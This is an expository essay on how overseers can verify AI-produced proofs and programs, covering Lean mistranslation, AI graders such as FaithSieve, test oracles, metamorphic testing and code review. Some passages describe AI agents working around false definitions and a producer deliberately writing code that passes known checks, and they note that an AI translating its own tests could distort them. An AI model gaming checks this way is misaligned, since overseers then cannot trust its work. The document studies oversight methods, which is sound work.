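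Lin and colleagues used 626 problems with a single right answer to measure how often two rival answers were both provable after translation into Lean. Their test flagged 1.8% of the problems when GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the statements, and 5.4% of the statements written by three open-weight models. The provers could prove an answer for only 46% of the open-weight models' statements, and about 12% of those had two proved answers. Mistranslation is probably more common than the flagged rates, because a wrong statement can still have only one provable answer, or the provers may not find the second.

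Proving rival answers can also catch mistakes that an AI reader misses. Lin and colleagues gave two AI judges all 225 statements that the test had flagged across their experiments. Both judges called 187 unfaithful, but both called 17 faithful. The judges changed their verdicts on those 17 after learning that Lean had accepted proofs of two different answers.

Mohammad and Sheikh's detector is more general. It tests what a statement implies and what implies it. They compared it with other methods on more than 2,000 translations, many with deliberate errors. With false alarms at about 3% or lower, their detector caught 89.6% of the errors, an AI judge caught 63.3%, trying to prove the statement caught 41.2%, and checking that Lean accepted the statement as well formed caught 11.4%.

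The detector has a logical weakness, however. Any two theorems imply each other, because a prover can prove either one without using the other. A strong enough prover could therefore derive the extreme value theorem from the useless version with swapped quantifiers. The detector gives its prover 30 seconds and a limited set of methods for each question, so its success may depend partly on the prover being weak. Better provers could make this kind of comparison less informative.

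### Erdős problem 124

In late November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a version of Erdős problem 124 in Lean. The problem is one of many by Paul Erdős that the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a discussion among Lean users, Kevin Buzzard wrote that the first step was for someone who knew the problem to confirm the statement, and that the proof was very short.

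One case of the problem is whether every large enough whole number is a sum of numbers chosen from the powers of 3 (1, 3, 9, ...), of 4 (1, 4, 16, ...) and of 7 (1, 7, 49, ...), using each at most once. Erdős posed the problem for any collection of bases d, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 meet this condition, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

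If the lists include 1, the answer is yes, and the proof takes a few lines. Take any power x in the lists. For each base d, the powers of d smaller than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Summing over all the bases gives at least x − 1, so each power is at most one more than the sum of all the smaller ones. By Brown's criterion, the sums then cover every positive whole number. The harder version of the problem leaves 1 out of the lists, so the sums start with gaps and this argument fails.

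Bloom explained that Erdős had published both versions. The harder one appeared in a 1996 paper with three co-authors, and the easier one in two of his problem collections in 1997. Aristotle solved the easier one. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis. Bloom thought Erdős might have miswritten the problem, but called this pure speculation.

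Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the case a misformalization. That seems unfair to whoever wrote the Lean statement, which matched a question Erdős did publish. His published wording may not have been what he meant. Comparing the Lean code with that wording could not have revealed this, and the very short proof was a better clue.

Other Erdős problems are ambiguous too, and Quanta Magazine credits Bloom with working out the most sensible version of each. The choice of version can change the answer. Problem 741 depends on the "density" of a set of whole numbers, which has several definitions. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that an AI agent disproved the problem under one definition and proved it under another, while it remains open under a third.

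They settled the statements for their own benchmark of 68 open conjectures before any AI system started work. Bloom reviewed all 18 statements that an AI pipeline had translated. Where a problem had several readings, he chose the one closest to the spirit of the problem, which was usually the hardest. Comparator then checks that the AI's proof is of exactly that statement.

### Familiar and unfamiliar definitions

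In established mathematics, the formal statement is usually as easy to check as it was for the Riemann hypothesis, because it is short and uses familiar definitions. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of conjectures about integer sequences, has a relatively low risk of mistranslation because its conjectures mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations, without long chains of definitions.

Proving later theorems also tests a definition. Suppose Mathlib's definition of "compact" mistakenly included the interval from 0 to 1 without its ends. The extreme value theorem would then be false, because the function f(x) = x gets as close to 1 as you like on that interval but never reaches a maximum. Anyone trying to prove the theorem would get stuck and eventually look at the definition. A definition that hundreds of proofs rely on has passed many tests like this, although a mistake in a case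 that no theorem covers could still survive.

New definitions haven't had this testing. In the discussion of problem 124, Buzzard gave the example of the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which is that two quantities attached to an elliptic curve are always equal. At the time, Mathlib defined elliptic curves but neither quantity. Anyone claiming a Lean proof would have had to supply both definitions, and a mistake in either could have made the quantities equal for a trivial reason.

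The risk grows when AI translates a whole theory, because later definitions depend on earlier ones. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, used AI agents to turn a logic textbook into more than 85,000 lines of Lean. Human experts spent about six person-months on the project and rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems. These figures show how much expert work the translation needed, though the 30% is not an error rate.

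One mistake concerned a rule for proving that something is true of everything. Under this rule, a claim proved about y holds for every object, provided that the proof assumes nothing special about y. This condition came at the end of a long definition, and the AI agent left it out. Without it, one can assume that y is even and conclude that every number is even. Lean accepted the faulty rule, and earlier checks missed the problem. The problem showed up only when an agent repeatedly failed to prove a later theorem. Even then, the agent couldn't tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong, and a human expert had to find the missing condition.

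Later theorems don't always expose the mistake. Feng and colleagues found that agents that inherited a false statement tended to work around it, and built more unfaithful statements on it. Other statements were so loose that the results depending on them became trivial to prove, so nobody got stuck. An overseer can guard against this by choosing some tests before seeing the translation, such as well-known theorems that the AI must prove from its definitions and false claims that it must refute. The overseer or someone independent should write the formal versions of these tests, since an AI that also translates the tests could distort them to fit its own mistakes.

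## Judging a proof written for people

Most mathematicians still write their proofs in prose, which leaves out many steps. An author may write "it is easy to see" where a Lean proof would need 200 lines, and expect the reader to fill in the missing steps. Whoever judges the proof has to decide whether they can be filled in. That can take nearly as much expertise as writing the proof did, so a capability gap between author and judge matters here in a way it doesn't for a proof in Lean.

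### What a referee does

Journals send a submitted proof to referees, usually unpaid experts in the same field. Few check every line. A referee often starts by looking for the lemma (an intermediate result) that overcomes the main difficulty, because a famously hard theorem is unlikely to follow from routine steps alone. The referee reads that lemma closely and tests it on special cases, such as small numbers or examples where the answer is already known.

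Referees also look for known obstacles. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described a function with the same kind of symmetry as the zeta function, but with zeros where the Riemann hypothesis would forbid them. Any argument that uses only the symmetry would also apply to their function, for which the conclusion is false. A referee checking a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis can therefore look for a step that uses a property their function lacks, such as the zeta function's formula as a product over the primes. If there is no such step, the referee can reject the proof without finding the mistake.

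Quick tests like these are good for rejecting proofs, but accepting one takes slower work. In the summer of 1993, Nick Katz read Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and emailed Wiles whenever he got stuck. One of his questions exposed a serious gap, and it took Wiles about a year to get around it, with help from Richard Taylor.

An author's reputation also gives the referee a rough idea of how often their proofs are right, which is p in the formula for the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Checking continues after publication, as other mathematicians use the result and run into problems if it is false. Three computer scientists argued in 1979 that this social process is what makes people believe theorems. It can be slow. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found the flaw only eleven years later.

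### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler proposed that equal balls cannot be packed more densely than in the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74% of space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in August 1998, part of it done with his student Samuel Ferguson. It had about 300 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. The text reduced the problem to several thousand arrangements of balls around a central one, and the programs ruled out those that might have allowed a denser packing than Kepler's.

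The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees to Hales's proof. After about four years, the head of the panel reported that the referees were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The editor told Hales that they had "run out of energy to devote to the problem". The journal published the text in 2005.

By then Hales had started Flyspeck, a project to formalize the whole proof, which he expected to take about 20 person-years. The team finished on August 10, 2014, using the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle, and Hales and 21 co-authors published the result in 2017. They found errors in the original proof, but none that overturned the theorem.

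The referees' remaining doubt was mostly about software. They could follow an argument on paper, but reading a program is a poor way to learn whether it computed thousands of bounds correctly. Formalization avoided this problem because the proof assistants checked the calculations as part of the proof.

### AI graders

AI models can now do some of a referee's reading. Ma and colleagues tested this in 2025 with ProofBench, a set of 435 AI-written solutions to 145 competition problems. Experts had marked each solution from 0 to 7, and the best AI grader was off by a little under one mark on average. When asked to pick the best of 16 attempts at each problem, the best grader chose proofs that averaged 4.14 marks, compared with 2.48 for a simple AI judge that only labelled proofs right or wrong, and 4.62 for human experts. But it was given reference solutions and marking schemes, which don't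 exist for open problems.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, combined an AI reader with Lean. Proving a proof's conclusion in Lean doesn't show that the original proof is correct. For example, an argument might read: "Let n be odd. Then n² leaves remainder 1 when divided by 16. So n² − 1 is divisible by 8." The second sentence is false, since 3² is 9, but the conclusion is true and follows from it. A Lean prover asked to show that n² − 1 is divisible by 8 for every odd n would find a different proof and miss the error.

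FaithSieve therefore breaks a proof into small moves, recording what the author has established before each one and what remains to be proved. An AI model gives each move a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The system takes the earliest move that scores above 0.6, along with a few before it, and writes out what each would need to establish. In this example, one of those claims would be "if n is odd, then n² leaves remainder 1 when divided by 16". The system translates the claim into Lean and, because it looks doubtful, has a prover try to refute it, which can be done with n = 3.

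The translation could itself be unfaithful, so an AI model first scores it:

faithfulness = √(assumptions × conclusion) × overall match

Each part lies between 0 and 1. A translation that keeps one of two assumptions (0.5) and the whole conclusion (1), with an overall match of 0.9, scores about 0.64. If the conclusion is completely wrong, the score is 0. The system revises translations that score too low, and ignores Lean's result for any it can't fix. It also treats a failed proof attempt as inconclusive, so a correct step isn't rejected just because it was too hard for the prover.

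Wang and colleagues tested the system on 350 olympiad-style proofs. Experts had either labelled each proof correct or marked its first wrong step. The table shows the share of proofs that each version correctly judged valid or invalid.

| Version | With GPT-5.4 | With Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| AI model judges the proof directly | 88.3% | 76.0% |
| Full FaithSieve | 93.7% | 89.1% |
| Faithfulness threshold relaxed | 86.3% | 86.0% |
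| Steps not split into smaller moves | 72.3% | 77.7% |

With the full system, the small open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B did slightly better than GPT-5.4 did when judging directly, which is encouraging for weaker overseers. With GPT-5.4, however, relaxing the faithfulness threshold made the results worse than not using Lean at all, evidently because formal evidence about the wrong statement can mislead a good judge.

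Locating mistakes was harder than judging whether a proof was correct. The full system with GPT-5.4 gave the wrong verdict on 22 of the 350 proofs, and on another 43 it correctly judged the proof to be wrong but identified the wrong step as the error. According to Wang and colleagues, AI judges working without such help often overlook small gaps in reasoning. Accuracy varied by subject, too. On a second set of 200 university-level proofs, the system judged all 40 in linear algebra correctly but only 16 of 20 in topology.

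An overseer can't work out the false acceptance rate from overall accuracy, because the 22 wrong verdicts could be wrong proofs accepted, correct proofs rejected, or a mixture. If half of the 350 proofs were wrong, the false acceptance rate could be anything from 0 to 12.6%. The test was also easier than the overseer's real task, because GPT-4o, a much older and weaker model, wrote all the proofs that GPT-5.4 judged.

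When FaithSieve rejects a step, it may have a counterexample that Lean has checked. But Lean has usually checked only a few moves of a proof that FaithSieve accepts, and an AI model has made the final judgment. Passing FaithSieve is therefore much weaker evidence than passing a kernel.

Research proofs are harder still to judge. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on the ten problems of First Proof, a challenge set by leading experts in their fields. OpenAI acknowledges in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of such proofs is hard to establish without expert review. The process included exchanges between the model and ChatGPT to verify the proofs. Even so, experts' feedback led OpenAI to conclude that one proof it had been confident in was wrong (dig.watch, *OpenAI model revises proof claim*). OpenAI thought at least five of the ten were likely correct, and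 several others were still under review.

### Masullo's draft

Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, written without AI, on November 20, 2026, the same day Alpöge released his Lean proof. Torres notes that Vakil had planned to wait another year. Brian Conrad, also at Stanford, had been reading the proof for months. Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that the manuscript was still "undergoing major revision", and experts could not yet judge whether its method succeeded. About eight hours after posting the proof, Vakil added that several people had written to him about problems they had found with the help of different AI models.

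Conrad already knew that the draft was unfinished, so this episode doesn't show that AI did in hours what a leading expert had failed to do in months. A reported problem may also turn out to be a misreading, or a gap that the author can repair, as Wiles did. AI readers raise many false alarms, as GPT-5.2 did when it looked for errors in Lean translations. Still, an expert can assess a specific complaint about one page far more easily than a 940-page manuscript, so even an unreliable AI reader can save a referee a lot of time.

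Alpöge's proof shows that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but not that Masullo's proof is right, because a true theorem can have wrong proofs. A Lean prover that was allowed to cite Alpöge's theorem could confirm that conclusion in Masullo's draft without using any of his argument, just as it could with the odd numbers.

### OpenAI's October release

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, although Torres cites a later count of 377 results. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. After consulting an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study about how to release the work, OpenAI put the papers in a public repository, with Lean versions of many of the proofs and a procedure for revising the papers.

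Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the results four days later in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. A complete Lean certificate accompanied 42% of the work, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. That check matters because, as Buzzard's post showed the following month, some of the Lean code did not state the paper's main theorem.

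By the time Leech and colleagues wrote, OpenAI had withdrawn three papers and repaired 14 others. These 17 papers are about 2.4% of the release, but that figure reflects only the faults found in four days. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in research at this level, and the histories of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Kepler conjecture suggest they are probably right.

A single sign error led to all three withdrawals, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains. The error invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two used a construction from that paper. Other papers in the release also rely on one another. One shows that no algorithm can determine, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its 62-page proof depends on two other new results from the release, which nobody had confirmed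 when Leech and colleagues wrote. If this paper and the two it depends on each independently had a 97% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be about 91%.

The most thoroughly checked paper was probably the 199-page proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which shows that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Its formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's existing zeta function. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have also unpacked the argument. They had not done this for other recent AI proofs. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari as writing that no one had imagined proving this without also proving the full Riemann hypothesis. A referee who relied on that expectation would have been suspicious of a correct paper.

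A valid Lean certificate doesn't necessarily verify the written proof that accompanies it. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on an earlier OpenAI result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The paper showed that the result's Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. An overseer could accept the theorem because of the Lean proof and still be misled by an intermediate step in the written proof.

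Readers of the October papers could also rely less on reputation than usual, because OpenAI listed only itself as the author. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, calls this highly unusual. He believes results that Lean has verified, but regards that belief as basically an appeal to authority, and says he does not know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them himself.

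The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so the released papers were a selected group. Suppose it had instead submitted a prose proof for every problem, and only 372 were right. Suppose also that a grader accepted 6.3% of the wrong proofs and rejected 6.3% of the right ones, which would match FaithSieve's overall accuracy on olympiad problems. About 40% of the proofs the grader accepted would then be wrong.

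Roughly 400 of the 722 papers came without a complete Lean proof, and human referees couldn't easily check them all. If an expert needed two weeks for each, the work would take about 15 years full-time. OpenAI plans to add more Lean proofs as it obtains them, which should leave fewer papers for referees to check.

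## Testing a program when the right output is unknown

An overseer can run a program, unlike a prose proof, and a million test runs may take only seconds. But the outputs are useful as evidence only if the overseer has some way to tell which are right. Software testers use the term "oracle problem" for the difficulty of telling right outputs from wrong ones.

The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described this problem in her 1982 paper "On Testing Non-testable Programs". People write some programs to find an answer that nobody has, such as the load on every beam of a bridge that hasn't been built. "The Oracle Problem in Software Testing" (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) repeats her point that such a program would be pointless if somebody already had the answer. Other programs produce more output than anyone can check. A tester can also be confident in a wrong answer and reject a correct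 program.

Testers can often recognise a wrong output without knowing the right one. In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, Cem Kaner gives the example of a program that multiplies 1.465732 by 2.74312 and returns 7,000,000. Few people know the exact product, but it has to lie between 2 and 6.

Knowing the right output isn't always enough to tell whether a program works. A program that adds 2 and 2 and returns 4 after ten hours is faulty, as is one that returns 4 and also deletes a file. A tester can't check for every side effect. For one office printer, Kaner found a file of 8,506 lines describing 176 diagnostic commands, and running any of them changes the printer state that the next one examines. A test can also fail a correct program. For example, a test that requires a page within a minute will fail if another computer has just sent the printer a long document.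 Kaner therefore treats an oracle as a fallible tool that helps someone decide whether a program passed.

### Where an oracle can come from

Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by where the oracle came from. In 317 of them, it came from a formal specification. Another 245 derived it from something else, such as an older version of the program, and 76 relied on obvious signs of trouble such as crashes. The remaining 56 dealt with cases where a person has to judge the output.

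Once someone has written a specification, a computer can check any number of outputs against it without further human effort. For example, a stack is a list where a program can add an item at the top ("push") or remove the top item ("pop"). One natural rule is that a push followed by a pop leaves the stack unchanged, and a computer can test this on thousands of stacks. An early testing system called DAISTS used a rule like this, but made an exception for full stacks, where there is no room for the new item and the pop removes an old one. If a tester forgot this exception, correct programs would fail the test. A failed test therefore shows that either the program or the specification is wrong, but not which.

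Most projects have no formal specification, and Barr and colleagues note that existing specifications quickly go out of date. A specification can also be too abstract to compare directly with the program's output.

Using an older version of the program as the oracle takes much less work. In regression testing, the tester runs both versions on the same inputs and looks for differences. This works well for finding accidental changes, but it misses every bug the old version already had and raises a false alarm wherever the programmer changed the behaviour on purpose.

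Software can also infer rules from past runs. A tool called Daikon starts with a large set of possible rules, runs the program, and keeps those that always held. If every account in the test runs had money in it, Daikon might infer that balances are always positive, and an overdrawn account would then look like a bug. People can remove incorrect rules by hand, but in one experiment that Barr and colleagues describe, participants misclassified half of the incorrect rules Daikon had inferred.

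Crashes, freezes and memory leaks are signs of a fault in almost any software, so a tester can look for them without knowing what the program is for. Fuzzing, a crude method often used to find security holes, runs a program on huge numbers of random inputs and checks whether it fails. Other tools look for faults typical of one kind of software, such as navigation problems in web applications. One study of this kind found anomalies and failures in 60% of the applications it examined. But a program that calculates the wrong tax bill usually shows none of these signs.

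If none of these is available, a person has to look at the output. People can use background knowledge that nobody has written down, but their time is expensive, and how well they judge depends on the test inputs. Computer-generated tests tend to contain strings like "q7#xv", and people have trouble knowing how a program should treat them. In a set of case studies, researchers used a model of natural language to make the strings more readable, and people then judged the results faster and more accurately.

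### Checking a relation between outputs

Metamorphic testing lets a tester check a program without knowing the correct outputs. The tester runs the program several times and checks whether the outputs relate to each other as they should.

Suppose the program calculates the sine of an angle x, measured in radians. For every x, sin(x) equals sin(π − x), so the tester can run the program on, for example, 0.5 and π − 0.5 (about 2.6416) and compare the outputs.

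Now suppose the programmer used the standard series for the sine but stopped after three terms:

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120

The routine gives 0.4794 for the sine of 0.5, which is right to four decimal places, but 0.6413 for the sine of 2.6416. The two sines should be equal because 2.6416 is π − 0.5, rounded, so the tester knows that the routine is faulty without looking up either value. The same check catches a routine that treats radians as degrees, which gives 0.0087 and 0.0461.

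A routine that always returns 0 passes, however, because 0 equals 0. The tester can add a second relation, sin²(x) + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1. This catches the zero routine but not one that returns −sin(x), since squaring removes the minus sign. Adding one known value, sin(π/2) = 1, catches the −sin(x) routine too. The table shows how five faulty routines fare, allowing for rounding errors of up to 0.0001.

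| Faulty routine | sin(x) = sin(π − x) | sin²(x) + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1 | sin(π/2) = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the series after three terms | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Mistakes radians for degrees | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Always returns 0 | Passes | Caught | Caught |
| Returns −sin(x) | Passes | Passes | Caught |
| Returns sin(5x) | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The last routine passes all three checks for every x. It even gives the correct value for the familiar sine of 30 degrees, because the sine of 150 degrees is also one half. At 45 degrees, however, it wrongly returns a negative number. Someone is unlikely to write sin(5x) by accident, but a producer that knew the three checks could write it deliberately.

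The relations can also be inequalities. Nobody knows the complete list of web pages that a search engine should return for "apples", but a search for "apples or pears" should return at least as many. Barr and colleagues describe researchers who tested Google and Yahoo with relations like this one. The idea came when two advanced searches of a digital library failed to find a paper that an equivalent general search found.

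According to Barr and colleagues, the biggest difficulty is finding good relations, because people usually have to work them out by hand. An overseer who knows little about the subject may not think of any. An AI system could suggest some, and the overseer could check each one separately, since a relation is usually much shorter than the program. Once the overseer trusts the relation, a violation is a certificate that the program is wrong, which anyone can check by running the two inputs again. A program can pass the check and still be wrong, as the zero routine shows.

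### Bugs in compilers

Metamorphic testing has been very successful with compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions a computer can run. A compiler can introduce a bug into a program whose source code is correct. Programmers rarely suspect this, because compilers are usually reliable.

One way to look for such bugs is differential testing, which means translating the same program with several compilers and comparing what the translated programs do. By 2014, a tool called Csmith had used this method on randomly generated C programs to find a few hundred bugs in two widely used compilers, GCC and LLVM. Most of these bugs made the compiler crash, which is hard to miss. It is more worrying when a compiler finishes normally but produces a program that does the wrong thing.

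*Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs* (Le, Afshari and Su, 2014) describes a way to look for those silent errors with only one compiler. A tool called Orion runs a program on some input and records which parts of the code never execute. It then deletes some of those parts at random. The shortened program must behave like the original on that input, because the deleted code never ran. But the compiler's translation has to work for every possible input, so the deletion can greatly change how the compiler optimises the program. If the two compiled programs give different results on the original input, the compiler has a bug.

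In one case, Orion started with a small program from GCC's test collection. The program passes some values to a function, which makes ten checks and stops the program if any value is wrong. All the values are right, so the stop instructions never run, and Orion deleted five of them. This made the function short enough for Clang, LLVM's C compiler, to copy into the main program as an optimisation. Two further optimisations then conflicted. One read three one-byte values as a single four-byte block, and the other treated that as an illegal read past the end of the data and left out the instructions that set the values. The developer who fixed the bug called its root cause "very, very concerning".

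In eleven months, Le and colleagues reported 147 confirmed bugs in GCC and LLVM. Most were silent mistranslations, and developers had fixed more than 100 of them by the end of that period. UC Davis' *EMI Project* now lists 1,602 reported bugs, 1,007 of them fixed, although the group has also added other ways of generating test programs. *Compiler Optimization Testing Based on Optimization-Guided Equivalence Transformations* (2025) describes a newer metamorphic method that found five more wrong optimisations in GCC and LLVM in a preliminary trial.

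Compilers suit this method unusually well. Millions of C programs are available as inputs, and the original and shortened programs must give exactly the same result, so a mismatch is almost always a real bug. Few other kinds of software have a relation this strict. Even so, Orion can't detect a bug that affects both programs in the same way, and the number of bugs it finds doesn't show how many remain.

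### Comparing independent versions

If no relation is available, an overseer can have several people write the program separately and compare the outputs. Engineers have also used this idea, called N-version programming, to keep critical systems running. Three versions run side by side, and the system uses whatever output at least two agree on.

If each of the three versions fails on one input in 1,000, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a million. But the failures may not be independent, because people who solve the same problem may find the same parts of it difficult. If two programmers both believe that every fourth year is a leap year, their programs will produce the same wrong result, that 1900 had a February 29.

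Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, without working together. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. After each version had passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a reference program.

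Six of the versions never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 of the tests, at least two versions failed, compared with about 130 such tests if the versions had failed independently. On two of the tests, eight versions failed.

This result weakens the assumption of independence much more than it weakens the case for comparing versions to find bugs. Averaged over every possible pair, two versions failed together on about 13 tests in a million, while independence would have predicted fewer than one. An average version failed on about 700 tests in a million, so comparing it with another version would have revealed a disagreement on about 98% of the tests it failed. Agreement still isn't proof of a right answer, because both versions failed on the remaining 2%, and two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same.

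Supporters of N-version programming objected that the programmers were students, that the problem was small, and that the development process lacked safeguards they recommended. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had made inaccurate statements about their work. More experienced teams might well share fewer mistakes, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other projects. But the objections give no reason to think that failures are independent. Knight and Leveson recommended using the method with care and including shared errors in any estimate of its reliability.

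Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing can't justify the assumption that systems fail independently at the extremely high levels of reliability the most critical software needs. If a system may fail only once in a billion hours, a tester would have to run it for about 114,000 years to expect one failure. Joint failures of two such systems should be rarer still.

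Comparison also can't detect code that reaches the right output for the wrong reason, as Patel and Hierons (2018) point out in *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems*. For example, a routine meant to square its input but written to double it gives 4 for 2. A correct version also gives 4, so the fault stays hidden until someone tries a number other than 0 or 2.

The main practical obstacle used to be the extra work, since three versions take about three times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes people experimenting with many versions of a program now that AI has made each one easy to produce. An overseer shouldn't assume that these versions fail independently. If the same model writes all of them from the same ambiguous request, it may well misread the request in the same way each time. The lean4lean proof checker inherited a bug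 from Lean's kernel through shared code, but programs can share a misunderstanding even if they share no code.

### Oracles written by AI

AI can also write the tests, including the expected outputs. *Test Oracle Automation in the Era of LLMs* (Molina, Gorla and d'Amorim, 2025) reviewed 37 studies that used language models to write oracles. In 29 of them, the oracles were assertions, which are short statements inside a test, such as "after two pushes, the stack is not empty".

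Some generated assertions fail programs that are behaving correctly. As many as 47% of the assertions generated by TOGA, a neural system from 2022, were false alarms of this kind. At that rate, even a small test suite becomes useless, because a correct program has only about a 4% chance of passing five assertions if false alarms are independent.

An assertion that records a bug as the expected behaviour is harder to notice than a false alarm. Suppose a shop wants to take 10% off every order of $100 or more, but the programmer writes the condition as "more than 100". An order of exactly $100 should cost $90, but the program charges $100. An AI model given only the code may work out what the code does and write a test that checks for a charge of $100. The test will pass. If someone later corrects the code, the test will fail, which will make the correction look like a mistake.

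Older test generators such as EvoSuite and Randoop run the program and deliberately turn whatever they observe into assertions. That is reasonable for regression testing, where the tester only wants to know whether something has changed, but it doesn't test whether the program was right in the first place.

Language models can use names, comments and general knowledge, so they could in principle do better. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) found that the models also tended to write oracles that captured what the program actually did rather than what it was expected to do. They wrote better oracles when the code had meaningful names, and their oracles had more potential to find faults than EvoSuite's. Current models are far stronger and probably make fewer such mistakes, but no model can recover an intention that isn't in the material it has. In the shop example, the code alone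 doesn't show whether the owner meant "100 or more" or "more than 100".

An overseer can make the problem worse by generating many tests and discarding those that fail, on the assumption that the AI got the expected output wrong. This removes the false alarms, but it also removes every test that found a bug. The remaining tests all match the program's current behavior, bugs included.

It is safer to have the AI write the tests from the request alone, before it sees any code. In the shop example, a model given the sentence "10% off orders of $100 or more" would write a test that checks for a price of $90, and the test would fail, as it should. When a test and a program disagree, a person still has to decide which matches what the customer wanted.

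### What human review costs now

Companies usually leave that decision to programmers, who read each other's changes before accepting them. A programmer submits a batch of changes, called a pull request, and a colleague comments on it, asks for revisions, and eventually approves it. AI has made the changes much easier to write, but reading them still takes a person's time.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, measured the effect with records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare the change at firms that had just adopted them with the change at firms that hadn't yet. The comparison gives the true effect only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in similar ways.

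The November 14, 2026 update of the paper uses data on 720,542 developers at 655 firms. Software Architektur im Stream's *Produktivität mit KI* (2026) also discusses this sample. Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) summarises the new estimates for firms that adopted AI agents, which can carry out whole programming tasks largely on their own.

| Measure | Change after adopting AI agents |
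|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Completed work items | +13.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |

Completed work grew much less than code did. Chen and Stratton call the 13.7% increase borderline, and in their August version, which used a somewhat different sample, they had ruled out an increase above 12%. The exact figure is unsettled, but they found the same gap in both versions and attributed it to code review both times. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar gap among more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Three generations of AI tools together increased saved code changes by 180%, but releases by only 30%. They also think human bottlenecks are the likely reason.

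Woodruff had expected overloaded reviewers to start approving changes without reading them, but these results changed his mind. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and bug reports per developer did not change significantly. He concluded that reviewers were still catching the bad code. That may be right, but the evidence is indirect. Woodruff acknowledges that firms that pay to track their engineers are probably more disciplined than most, and that bug reports are a poor measure of serious failures. The data also don't include the number of errors reviewers missed, so they can't be used to calculate a false acceptance rate.

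It is also unclear how much more carefully people were reading. Review labour rose by 43.4% and the number of pull requests by 35.7%. If the two figures are comparable, labour per pull request rose by only about 6%, and much of the extra delay was probably waiting time.

Hiring more reviewers would help only slowly. People who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews, and a new employee needs time to learn it. AI could take over some of the work, but people still did most of the reviewing even though 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI review tools.

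Firms have a strong incentive to speed up review. In Chen and Stratton's model, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its present pace, and 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding does. Woodruff worries about how managers will respond to those numbers. Smaller changes and better tests could make review faster without making it worse. Managers could also get faster approvals by letting reviewers read less, and a chart of approval times would look the same in both cases.

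## Measuring how many errors a check would catch

Nobody could tell from Chen and Stratton's data how many bugs the reviewers had missed, because the total number of bugs was unknown. An overseer can avoid this problem by deliberately creating wrong outputs and counting how many the check passes. The hard part is making these errors resemble the producer's own.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing applies this idea to software tests. It starts with a program that passes all its tests and has four steps:

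1. Make many copies of the program, each with one small change, such as `<` in place of `<=` or a deleted line. These copies are called mutants.
2. Run the tests on every mutant.
3. Count a mutant as detected if at least one test fails.
4. Set aside the equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original on every input. No test could detect them.

The result is a score for the tests:

mutation score = mutants detected / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

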